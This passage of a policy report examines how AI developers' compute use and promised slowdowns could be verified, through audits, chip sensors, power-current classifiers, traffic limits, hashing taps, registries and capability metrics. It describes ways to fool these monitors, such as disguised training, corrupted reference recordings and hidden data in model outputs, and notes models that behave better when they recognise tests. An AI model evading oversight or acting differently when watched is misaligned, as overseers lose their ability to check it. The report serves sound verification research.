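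The auditor could at least check that the large accounts belong to real customers who pay their bills. Misuse classifiers already run on conversations as they pass through, so another classifier could sort the traffic at the same point and keep only a label. Real customers also use models for AI research, so even a transcript wouldn't settle every case, and the auditor would want to know whether the results came back to the company.

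Customer conversations can also contribute to research if the company trains on them. Larsen and Dean's log has a field for this, and their definition includes text that the company paraphrases before training on it. However, the company may decide to train on stored conversations months later, after it has published its report for the period. It would then have to correct that report, or the compute used to generate the conversations would never count as capabilities. The AI Futures Project suggests a simpler rule, under which companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. The ban on buying data would stop an outside firm from generating data with the company's public model and selling it back.

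A company could do plenty of such work on other people's machines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a perfect audit of all five would leave most of it unexamined. Larsen and Dean are particularly worried about the use of outside compute and the misclassification of research because both can happen without anybody telling an explicit lie. Staff under pressure to meet a cap may get into the habit of giving borderline projects the convenient label. Larsen and Dean propose that the company state in each report that it does neither, so that doing either would make the report false.

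### What a 6% error would mean

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit an audit's error to about 6% despite this incentive, but that figure is an estimate and wasn't measured in an actual audit.

Their summary of the claim doesn't specify what the 6% is a share of. The likeliest meaning is the company's total compute, since the disclosure divides up that total and hidden work could be anywhere in the fleet. The calculation of leaks earlier in this account used the same meaning. Other readings would make a large difference for a company that declares 15% of its compute as capabilities R&D:

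| 6% of what? | Possible hidden research | Highest real share |
|---|---|---|
| All the company's compute | 6 points | 21% |
| The compute declared as something other than capabilities R&D | 5.1 points | 20.1% |
| The compute declared as capabilities R&D | 0.9 points | 15.9% |

Only the last reading would make the audit precise enough for a tight cap. Under the first reading, the company could do 40% more capabilities research than it declared. The error also wouldn't average out over many reports the way random mistakes do, because a cheating company would hide research in every report.

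Six percent of total compute is still enough for a large training run. In the fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents, it comes to two million chip-hours a fortnight, enough to pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP within two months. An audit that met Larsen and Dean's target could therefore show that a company had cut its research substantially, but couldn't rule out a hidden training run of that size. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly expresses doubt that checking only aggregates, such as the split between training and inference, would be enough for an agreement between rival states.

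### Secrecy and cost

To classify research properly, an auditor needs to see code, datasets and experiments, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Arms control has long faced the same difficulty. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could help tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

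VCAD reduces the problem by giving the public only the percentages and showing the logs only to the auditor. The percentages may still help a competitor, since a sudden rise in research compute could reveal that a new model is on the way. Lifland considers publication desirable but less essential than the verified records, so a company could in principle give the figures only to a regulator. The AI Futures Project also suggests using AI systems as auditors, because operators can wipe an AI's memory afterwards. The AI then couldn't take secrets to its next job, as a human auditor could, but the company and the regulator would both have to trust its judgment. War on the Rocks warns that an AI that is better at detecting violations is also better at inferring secrets from the same data.

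The cost is easier to defend, because cloud providers already collect much of the necessary data for billing, and a company that runs its own data centres needs similar records to schedule jobs. Most of the new expense is classifying the work and paying auditors. The AI Futures Project thinks that, for domestic regulation, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might even be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the government harshly penalized lying. It would still prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

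### Receipts from the chips

A more ambitious form of compute accounting would have the hardware keep the records instead of the company. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that observes the chip's work and issues signed "receipts" recording how many operations went into each result. When one chip passes the result to another, the receipt goes with it, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its random starting settings and add up all the operations along the way.

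The company can also use the receipts to prove that it has no capacity left for a hidden training run, by showing that the receipts for all its work and signed evidence of idle time add up to the data centre's full capacity. This is the same balance sheet as before, but the company can no longer enter a false number of operations or call a busy chip idle without defeating the hardware. It can also reveal less about its work, because the processors can combine thousands of receipts into a single statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train.

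A company could start logging for VCAD with the chips it already has, whereas Petrie and colleagues' design would need secure processors and enclosures that even a state could not break into. They expect early versions to be less secure than that. A company could also keep chips without this hardware, so someone would still have to count all its chips.

Receipts would help much less with classification. They could show which code ran and on what data, but not whether a researcher meant to make the model safer or more capable. Also, if training data produced by another model arrives from outside without receipts, the count omits the compute used to make it. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem that they think is probably solvable.

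## What chips, cables and power lines reveal

A company can leave work out of its own compute log, but the chips that do the work still draw electricity, give off heat and exchange data. An outsider can check the log by measuring these, and the company can't simply rewrite the measurements. Researchers have tried several such measurements, mostly on one or a few chips, and mostly to tell whether a chip is training a model or only running one.

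Training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. In both, chips pass the text forward through the model. In training, they then work backwards through the model to calculate how each setting should change, and finally update the settings. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A company can spread the energy use over a longer period, but it can't do the training without it.

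### The chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and other signs of activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine of these readings, taken once a second. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data from nine chip models, covering training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, 98.9% recall and a 3.1% false-positive rate.

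The researchers then tried to defeat the classifier, devising 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retraining it after each round. To imitate a trick that a regulator has never seen, they left one family out of the classifier's training and tested the classifier on that family. It caught AI training spread over several chips at least 99.6% of the time. The hardest disguises came from an attacker who had studied how the classifier worked, and against these it was right only 43% to 87% of the time. After being trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught every case, so a new trick is most likely to succeed the first time somebody uses it.

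A false-positive rate of 3.1% also means that most alarms would be false if hidden training were rare. If one stretch of chip time in a thousand contained hidden training, the classifier would catch nearly all of it, but only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

The bigger weakness is that the operator's software reads the sensors. A cheating company could report invented readings, or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware that protects the readings at their source, signs them on the way to the auditor and proves that nobody has altered the monitoring program. Without that hardware, the 98.2% accuracy applies only to a company that disguises its work but doesn't falsify the data. In *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman plans further experiments with sensors outside the chip, including a thermal camera, microphones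 and magnetic sensors.

### Measuring the current from outside

An auditor's own sensor doesn't rely on the company's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up changes in current, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 other workloads, taking ten million readings a second. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the final update of the model's settings, when the chip probably spends most of its time waiting for memory and draws less power.

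Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four ways of making training look like inference, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They trained the classifier on three of the disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only between 48% and 88% for the other, which updates a small fraction of the model's settings and does a lot of inference between updates. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch a disguise they hadn't anticipated.

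Large training runs may be harder to recognise than these recordings suggest. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update. A single training step on a very large model can last around ten seconds, so a five-second recording might miss the update altogether. An auditor would probably have to record for longer, or all the time.

### A model of permitted work

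Both of these classifiers learned from examples of prohibited work, and both did worst on a disguise they had no examples of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) needs no examples of cheating, because it fits a model only to permitted work that the operator had declared and treats anything that doesn't resemble it as suspicious.

Kimpson used a Rogowski coil to record 23.4 hours of current from a chip that was idle, training or doing inference. The test treated training as prohibited and the other two states as permitted. A model flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows that contained training, including training disguised in any of five ways. Kimpson then ran the model as a continuous monitor while the chip switched between declared inference and hidden training. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds,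 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That is the best published result of its kind. As recently as April 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, could find no study that gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. But one alarm in 8.8 hours is a good rate only for a single chip. If an auditor monitored 10,000 chips separately and each had the same rate:

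10,000 chips × 24 hours ÷ 8.8 hours per alarm ≈ 27,000 alarms a day

That is one false alarm every three seconds, though the estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 700 to 150,000 alarms a day, and even 700 is too many to investigate by hand.

The auditor therefore has to combine evidence from many chips. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once, whereas false alarms may be scattered. The auditor could react only when at least three of the eight chips in a server raise an alarm within the same minute. If false alarms were independent, they would meet this threshold less than once a day across all 1,250 servers. But they may well not be independent, because the chips in a server usually work on the same job, and an unusual but legitimate job could set off all eight. Nobody can tell how well this would work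 until someone records many chips together in a real data centre.

The method also depends on the reference recording, the sample of permitted work used to fit the model. An incomplete recording soon becomes obvious because it causes false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A corrupt recording is more dangerous. If the operator secretly runs training while the auditor is recording permitted work, the model learns to treat training as normal. The monitor can then miss hidden training later, yet it appears to work perfectly because it raises no alarms on declared work.

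To prevent this, an auditor would have to know what the chip was doing during the recording, for example by supervising the software. The auditor could also run a known training job from time to time and see whether the alarm goes off. These checks would have to continue for as long as the monitoring did, because a new model or a change in the inference software could make permitted work look unfamiliar and require a new recording, which the company could also corrupt.

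### Limiting the traffic between chips

The data that chips exchange can also distinguish training from inference. When thousands of chips train one model, each group processes different text, and the groups must combine their updates to the model after every step. In inference, each group can process its own customers' requests without exchanging data with the others.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data groups of chips would send and receive during training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each group would send and receive more than a terabyte at every step, or on the order of 100 billion bytes a second. A group of 72 chips doing inference would need only about 1.4 million bytes a second. An auditor could monitor this traffic for signs of training, or a device could cap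 it at a level that allows inference but makes large-scale training impractically slow.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype from two machines with two A100 chips each. Training sent two to three gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference averaged about ten kilobytes a second. They chose a limit of one megabyte a second. Image generation came closest to it, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for that.

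They also tried a training method that communicates less, in which the two machines worked separately for 500 steps before sharing their results. This cut total traffic about a hundredfold, from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second and set off the alarm. Under a hard cap of one megabyte a second, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. Judging by its traffic, the original run would have taken about an hour and a half, so the cap would have slowed training roughly twentyfold even with this method.

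Better methods of this kind could defeat the limit, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider them the main threat to it. Their prototype would also be easy to cheat because the company's own machines measure the traffic. According to their paper, the engineering firm Amodo has built a limiter that uses separate network processors. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes putting one at the edge of each "pod", which might be a rack of 72 chips.

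Chips inside a pod can still train a model together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier calculations, the group would take more than six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A bandwidth limit could therefore prevent large training runs, but it would do little to stop small experiments, which is a serious gap if the promise is to cap research rather than training. Barnett found that about half of past algorithmic innovations would have been possible on eight H100s.

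Reinforcement learning is also a problem for both bandwidth limits and current sensors. It is mostly inference, in which the model attempts tasks, with a small amount of conventional training. A company could run the attempts on chips that appear to be serving customers and do the training on a few others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether interconnect limits would prevent this. American companies now use more than half of their compute for such methods, so a detector that can only tell training from inference would misclassify much of what they do.

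### Fingerprinting the traffic

To learn exactly what the work was, and not only its type, an auditor needs the data itself. Companies will not hand over their customers' conversations and their model weights, but they could hand over hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the data. The same data always produces the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The auditor would keep the hashes and the company would keep the data. Later, the auditor could pick some hashes at random and require the company to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The company couldn't substitute more innocent-looking data because the hashes wouldn't match.

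The auditor needs surprisingly few checks. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them at random,

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, an auditor would have a 96% chance of detecting a company that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. If 6% of the records were false, the same share as the audit error Larsen and Dean hope for in their compute disclosures, 50 checks would give a 95% chance. However, one record might be a customer's question and another a week of training on 10,000 chips. The auditor should therefore pick records in proportion to the compute they used, because giving every record the same chance of being checked could easily miss a large training run.

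Neither side has to trust the other's electronics in this design. A passive glass splitter copies the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the company can see everything the auditor receives. Another part of the device rewrites the technical labels on each data packet and evens out the packets' timing, since a company could use either to send a hidden message.

The design would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself. A company could still hide information in the model's answers. A model often has several acceptable choices for the next word, and small numerical differences between runs make it difficult to check which one it should have produced, so the choices themselves can encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token even when a verifier re-runs the work. In the worst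 case, with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days.

The complete device does not exist yet, but engineers have tested parts of it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to hash traffic on a link running at 400 gigabits a second. A server with 32 processor cores could keep up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but lost data when they were 512 bytes or smaller. A more compact network processor handled only about 162 gigabits a second. Links inside the newest data centres run at up to 1,600 gigabits a second.

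Small packets are common in the traffic that matters most here, because chatbots send their answers a word or so at a time. Cankaya and colleagues assume packets of about 200 bytes. But they expect typical links at the edge of a data centre to carry 100 gigabits a second, a quarter of the speed Amodo tested, so the problem may be manageable there.

The faster hashing methods in Amodo's test also rely on a secret key, and someone who knew the key could probably forge a match, so the auditor has reason to keep it from the company. But in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the company needs the key to recalculate the hashes and check that the auditor's device isn't leaking secrets. BLAKE3, the only method in the traffic test that needs no key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. Engineers will have to find a faster method that needs no key or a safe way to reveal keys after use.

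Hashing the traffic between chips inside the data centre would provide more evidence, but it is harder. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that it is unclear whether the light in those cables would need amplification after a splitter diverts some of it.

### Running the work again

Once an auditor has demanded the data behind a hash, someone must check whether it matches the company's description. The most direct way is to rerun the job on a machine the auditor trusts and compare the results. If the company declared that a certain model answered a certain question, that model should give the same answer when rerun on the same question.

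*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how rival states could do this without giving away secrets. Each side would supply a computer it trusts, and both computers would sit in an isolated room inside the company's facility. They would re-run the sampled job, check whether it followed the rules and compare their findings. If they agreed, only a minimal result would leave the room, perhaps just the hashes of any suspicious data. A company that could not produce the data would fail the check, but a mismatch in the results would lead to an investigation, since a technical fault could also cause it. The draft's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

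Exact repetition is hard because chips round off numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order of the operations, which may change with the number of customers a chip is serving at the time. Cankaya and colleagues say that inference is already exactly repeatable on many systems if the verifier uses the same hardware and software and groups the requests in the same way. They also point out that DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's output repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. The company being checked would then have to log how it ran each job.

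If exact repetition isn't possible, a verifier can still test whether an answer is plausible for the declared model. Models normally use random numbers to choose among likely words. Cankaya and colleagues cite a method by Rinberg and colleagues in which the verifier knows those random numbers and can predict nearly every word. An answer from a different model would soon contain words that don't fit the predictions. In a test with one open model, the method reduced a cheater's capacity for hidden messages to less than 0.5% of what unchecked output would allow. The estimate of 0.1 bits per token comes from this result.

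Such a check can confirm that the declared model produced an answer, but not what else the chip was doing at the time. The auditor also needs to know how much computing the declared work should have taken and whether the chip did more. The current sensors could help establish this.

Training takes too long to repeat in full, so a verifier would re-run only short stretches of it. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run is an unsolved problem. Even a re-run that matches the original perfectly doesn't show what the work was for.

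### Chips nobody declared

Sensors and taps can monitor only the buildings they are installed in. A company or state that wanted to break an agreement might find it easier to use an undeclared data centre. The size it would need depends on the training run. The table gives a hypothetical calculation for a six-month run on H100s, assuming each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

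| Size of hidden training run | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 220 megawatts |

A site at the EU threshold would use two megawatts, as many hospitals and factories do, so it could go unnoticed. A site using 220 megawatts would need its own power station or a grid connection that is hard to attribute to another use. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power figure in every row will fall over time. A developer willing to wait a year also needs only half as many chips.

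Satellites can photograph large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for use, but only for coarse detection. Electricity use and heat don't show whether a site is training AI or running climate simulations or other heavy computing. These signals are even less useful for detecting small sites. BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to their main verification methods.

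Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Very few factories make advanced chips, so a registry could record each one as it leaves the factory and follow it to its data centre. Inspectors would count the chips there and install cameras to check that none left. This could begin immediately if governments gave inspectors access. It would also help against a developer who spreads a training run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which might individually look too small to worry about.

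The number of chips that a registry cannot locate limits the combined size of all hidden sites. That number can be large even if the registry is good. If a registry lost track of 1% of ten million chips, the missing 100,000 would be enough for six runs of 10^26 FLOP. At 0.1%, the missing chips would still be enough for six runs of 10^25 FLOP. A registry would also leave out chips sold before it began, unless their owners declared them, and chips that fall below its definition of an AI chip. Chinese companies have bought more than a million graphics cards just under the American export limits, which shows how many chips such a definition can exclude.

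Chips could also help show where they are by answering signals from a server whose position is known. The delay would limit how far away a chip could be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity. Someone who extracted the key could move the chip elsewhere and use the key to answer from the original place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by physical peculiarities of the hardware instead of a key.

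### Smuggled and rented chips

Public evidence on the scale of chip smuggling was still mostly indirect in late 2026. The United States has a much smaller lead in usable compute than in production, but that difference doesn't show how many chips were smuggled and how much compute was obtained legally. Trade figures can reveal changes, such as the drop in Chinese server imports after Malaysia began to require permits. But smugglers can switch routes or declare the goods as something else, so a fall in the official figures may overstate the fall in chips arriving.

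Registries and location checks would make smuggling riskier because someone would have to explain each missing chip. They would not help with chips that stay at their registered location but are rented to someone else. The White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on rented chips in Thailand, and a registry could have listed all of those chips correctly. Monitoring rented chips requires cloud providers to identify their customers, and the taps or sensors described above to check what those customers run.

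### People who know

A hidden data centre also needs people to build, supply and run it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and nearly ready to use, but can't say how effective the programmes would be, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. In a hypothetical case where each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. A project would be closer to the second figure if it divided its work so that few people understood its purpose, or if AI agents did most of the work. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a threat from their employer or government might silence them all.

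Interviews could expose inconsistencies between employees' accounts, though some people lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and break into computers without the other side's consent. But an agency that finds a violation may not want to reveal how it knows, which makes it hard to convince others.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers, three based on hardware and three on people. In their scheme, each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and the others would provide backup.

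| Layer | What it would contribute | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of the software a chip ran | Basic features are on sale; versions that could withstand a hostile state are proposals |
| Network taps | Fingerprints of traffic, for comparison with declared work | Prototypes of parts; the complete gateway is a design |
| Physical sensors, with re-running of samples | Whether chips did more or different work than declared | Laboratory experiments, mostly on single chips |
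| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of violations, including hidden sites | Precedents in other fields; could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Precedents in other fields; could start soon |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's help | Exists, but outsiders can rarely check it |

Using several layers of verification helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss a fifth of violations independently, fewer than one violation in a hundred will escape all three. But an undeclared data centre would have no taps or sensors, and its owner could have removed any special security features from the chips. All three hardware layers would then fail together, and inspectors would have to rely on people and the search for missing chips. The layers are more independent inside a declared data centre,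 where someone hiding a training run would have to falsify the chip's readings, disguise the current and account for the traffic at the same time.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until research has made substantial progress. Some of that research is under way. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting racks of H100s with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack, and that team will publish its failures as well as its successes. The company writes in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* that it wants to find out which combinations of power measurements, network data, signed evidence from chips and re-running survive an attack, and at what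 cost.

Much of the remaining work has barely begun. According to *Fides*, an open-source prototype of a network tap, Amodo found that only four of the 17 strands of engineering work it reviewed for taps and re-running were active. New chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that building reliable compute meters into them would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of those chips into use would take another four years.

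## Whether AI progress has actually slowed

Sensors and logs can show what a company did with its chips, but not whether dangerous capabilities arrived any later, because better methods can make up for missing compute. Finding out whether progress has slowed therefore requires measuring the models themselves. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the frontier less well than people expect.

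### Three yardsticks

The oldest yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The developer runs it through text that was kept out of its training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

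A lower log-perplexity is better. A value of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and 0.76 means about 47%. Engineers also call this the pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

Benchmarks test skills more directly, but each one is useful only for a few years, until models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many of them into one scale with a method from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

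expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so old and new models can share a scale even if no single benchmark suits both. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50% and a model with a capability of 165 would score 95%. Another ten points of capability would raise the score by only four percentage points, so an index without enough hard benchmarks becomes imprecise for the most capable models.

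Anthropic uses its own version, the AECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's, as hugobowne's notes, *Epoch AI*, point out. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the AECI to use 11 evaluations instead of 25, and all the past scores moved slightly, according to abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. New and old scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same edition.

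METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take human experts. The original tasks ranged from single steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time, and the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

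Hours are easier to understand than index points, but the best models are now too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than two years of progress at the 2019–2025 pace of one doubling every seven months. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Once a model reaches that limit, the tasks can't show whether its successor is slightly or vastly better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder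 to measure.

### OpenAI's case for perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity figures since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use them to set common limits. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how much smarter AI becomes than people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before anyone passes each threshold. They consider perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds.

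In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training mostly draws them out. GPT-3.5, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason productively in writing. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, one after another. Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which value, so a test for known dangers could miss a new one. Measuring perplexity would at least show that a model had reached a range where its abilities were not yet known. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

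Perplexity also remains useful after models have saturated a benchmark, and it applies equally to research by humans and by AI. It also helps verify a delay early, because the developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends.

Under the proposal, developers would wait at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached some milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. But the proposal has a large gap. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

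### What perplexity misses

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons to doubt it as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with AECI scores, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports as follows:

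| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

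The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Anyone who relied on perplexity alone during those years would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly stopped making progress.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out advances like written reasoning, and OpenAI never proposed to use it alone. The disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give it. If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining, a perplexity limit caps how capable the model can eventually become. But nobody knows how much ability is left to draw out, and in GPT-4o's case it was a great deal.

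Kaplan's second objection is that developers can manipulate the number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) mentions the training set-up and the evaluation format as ways to do this. On most benchmarks, a company is tempted to make its model look better than it is, but under a perplexity limit it would want the model to look worse, which is generally easier.

Even honest figures are hard to compare. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tests its models on a held-out snapshot of its own code, which competitors normally don't have. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.125. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead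 would solve the token problem. Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test text and tokens, with permission, and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Readers can compare only the slopes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves.

A slope is hard to interpret too, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable and nobody knows how much. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.76 to 0.69. The model has eliminated 44% of its avoidable error if a perfect predictor would score 0.60, but only 15% if a perfect predictor would score 0.30. As models approach the minimum possible error, the curve will flatten even if their abilities grow as fast as ever, which could easily look like a slowdown.

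The third objection is that companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals nobody intended. Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the wait to find better training methods, which is the software overhang described earlier.

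Anthropic has some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. In its automated tests of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. But Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so part of the improvement may be that they behave better during tests. Kaplan also accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which supports OpenAI's view that pretraining progress makes monitoring harder.

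Kaplan would combine several measures, including an index like the ECI that covers the finished model, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to turn into a limit, since the measures may conflict and somebody would have to decide which one takes precedence.

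### How long a slowdown stays hidden

Any of these yardsticks contains error, and a slowdown has to grow larger than the error before anyone can see it. In a hypothetical case, a company has been progressing by one unit a month and a promise halves its pace. One measurement of its capability has a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of two units. By convention, a difference counts as real when it reaches two standard errors, here four units. The company falls half a unit further behind each month, so

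months until the shortfall reaches two standard errors = (2 × 2) / 0.5 = 8

After four months the company is two units behind, a gap that random error could easily produce. After eight months it is four units behind, but a measurement has only an even chance of showing a gap at least that large, because the error is as likely to reduce the measured gap as to increase it. After a year, the chance of measuring a gap of four units or more rises to 84%. If the starting level is also uncertain by two units, the gap takes more than eleven months, rather than eight, to reach two standard errors.

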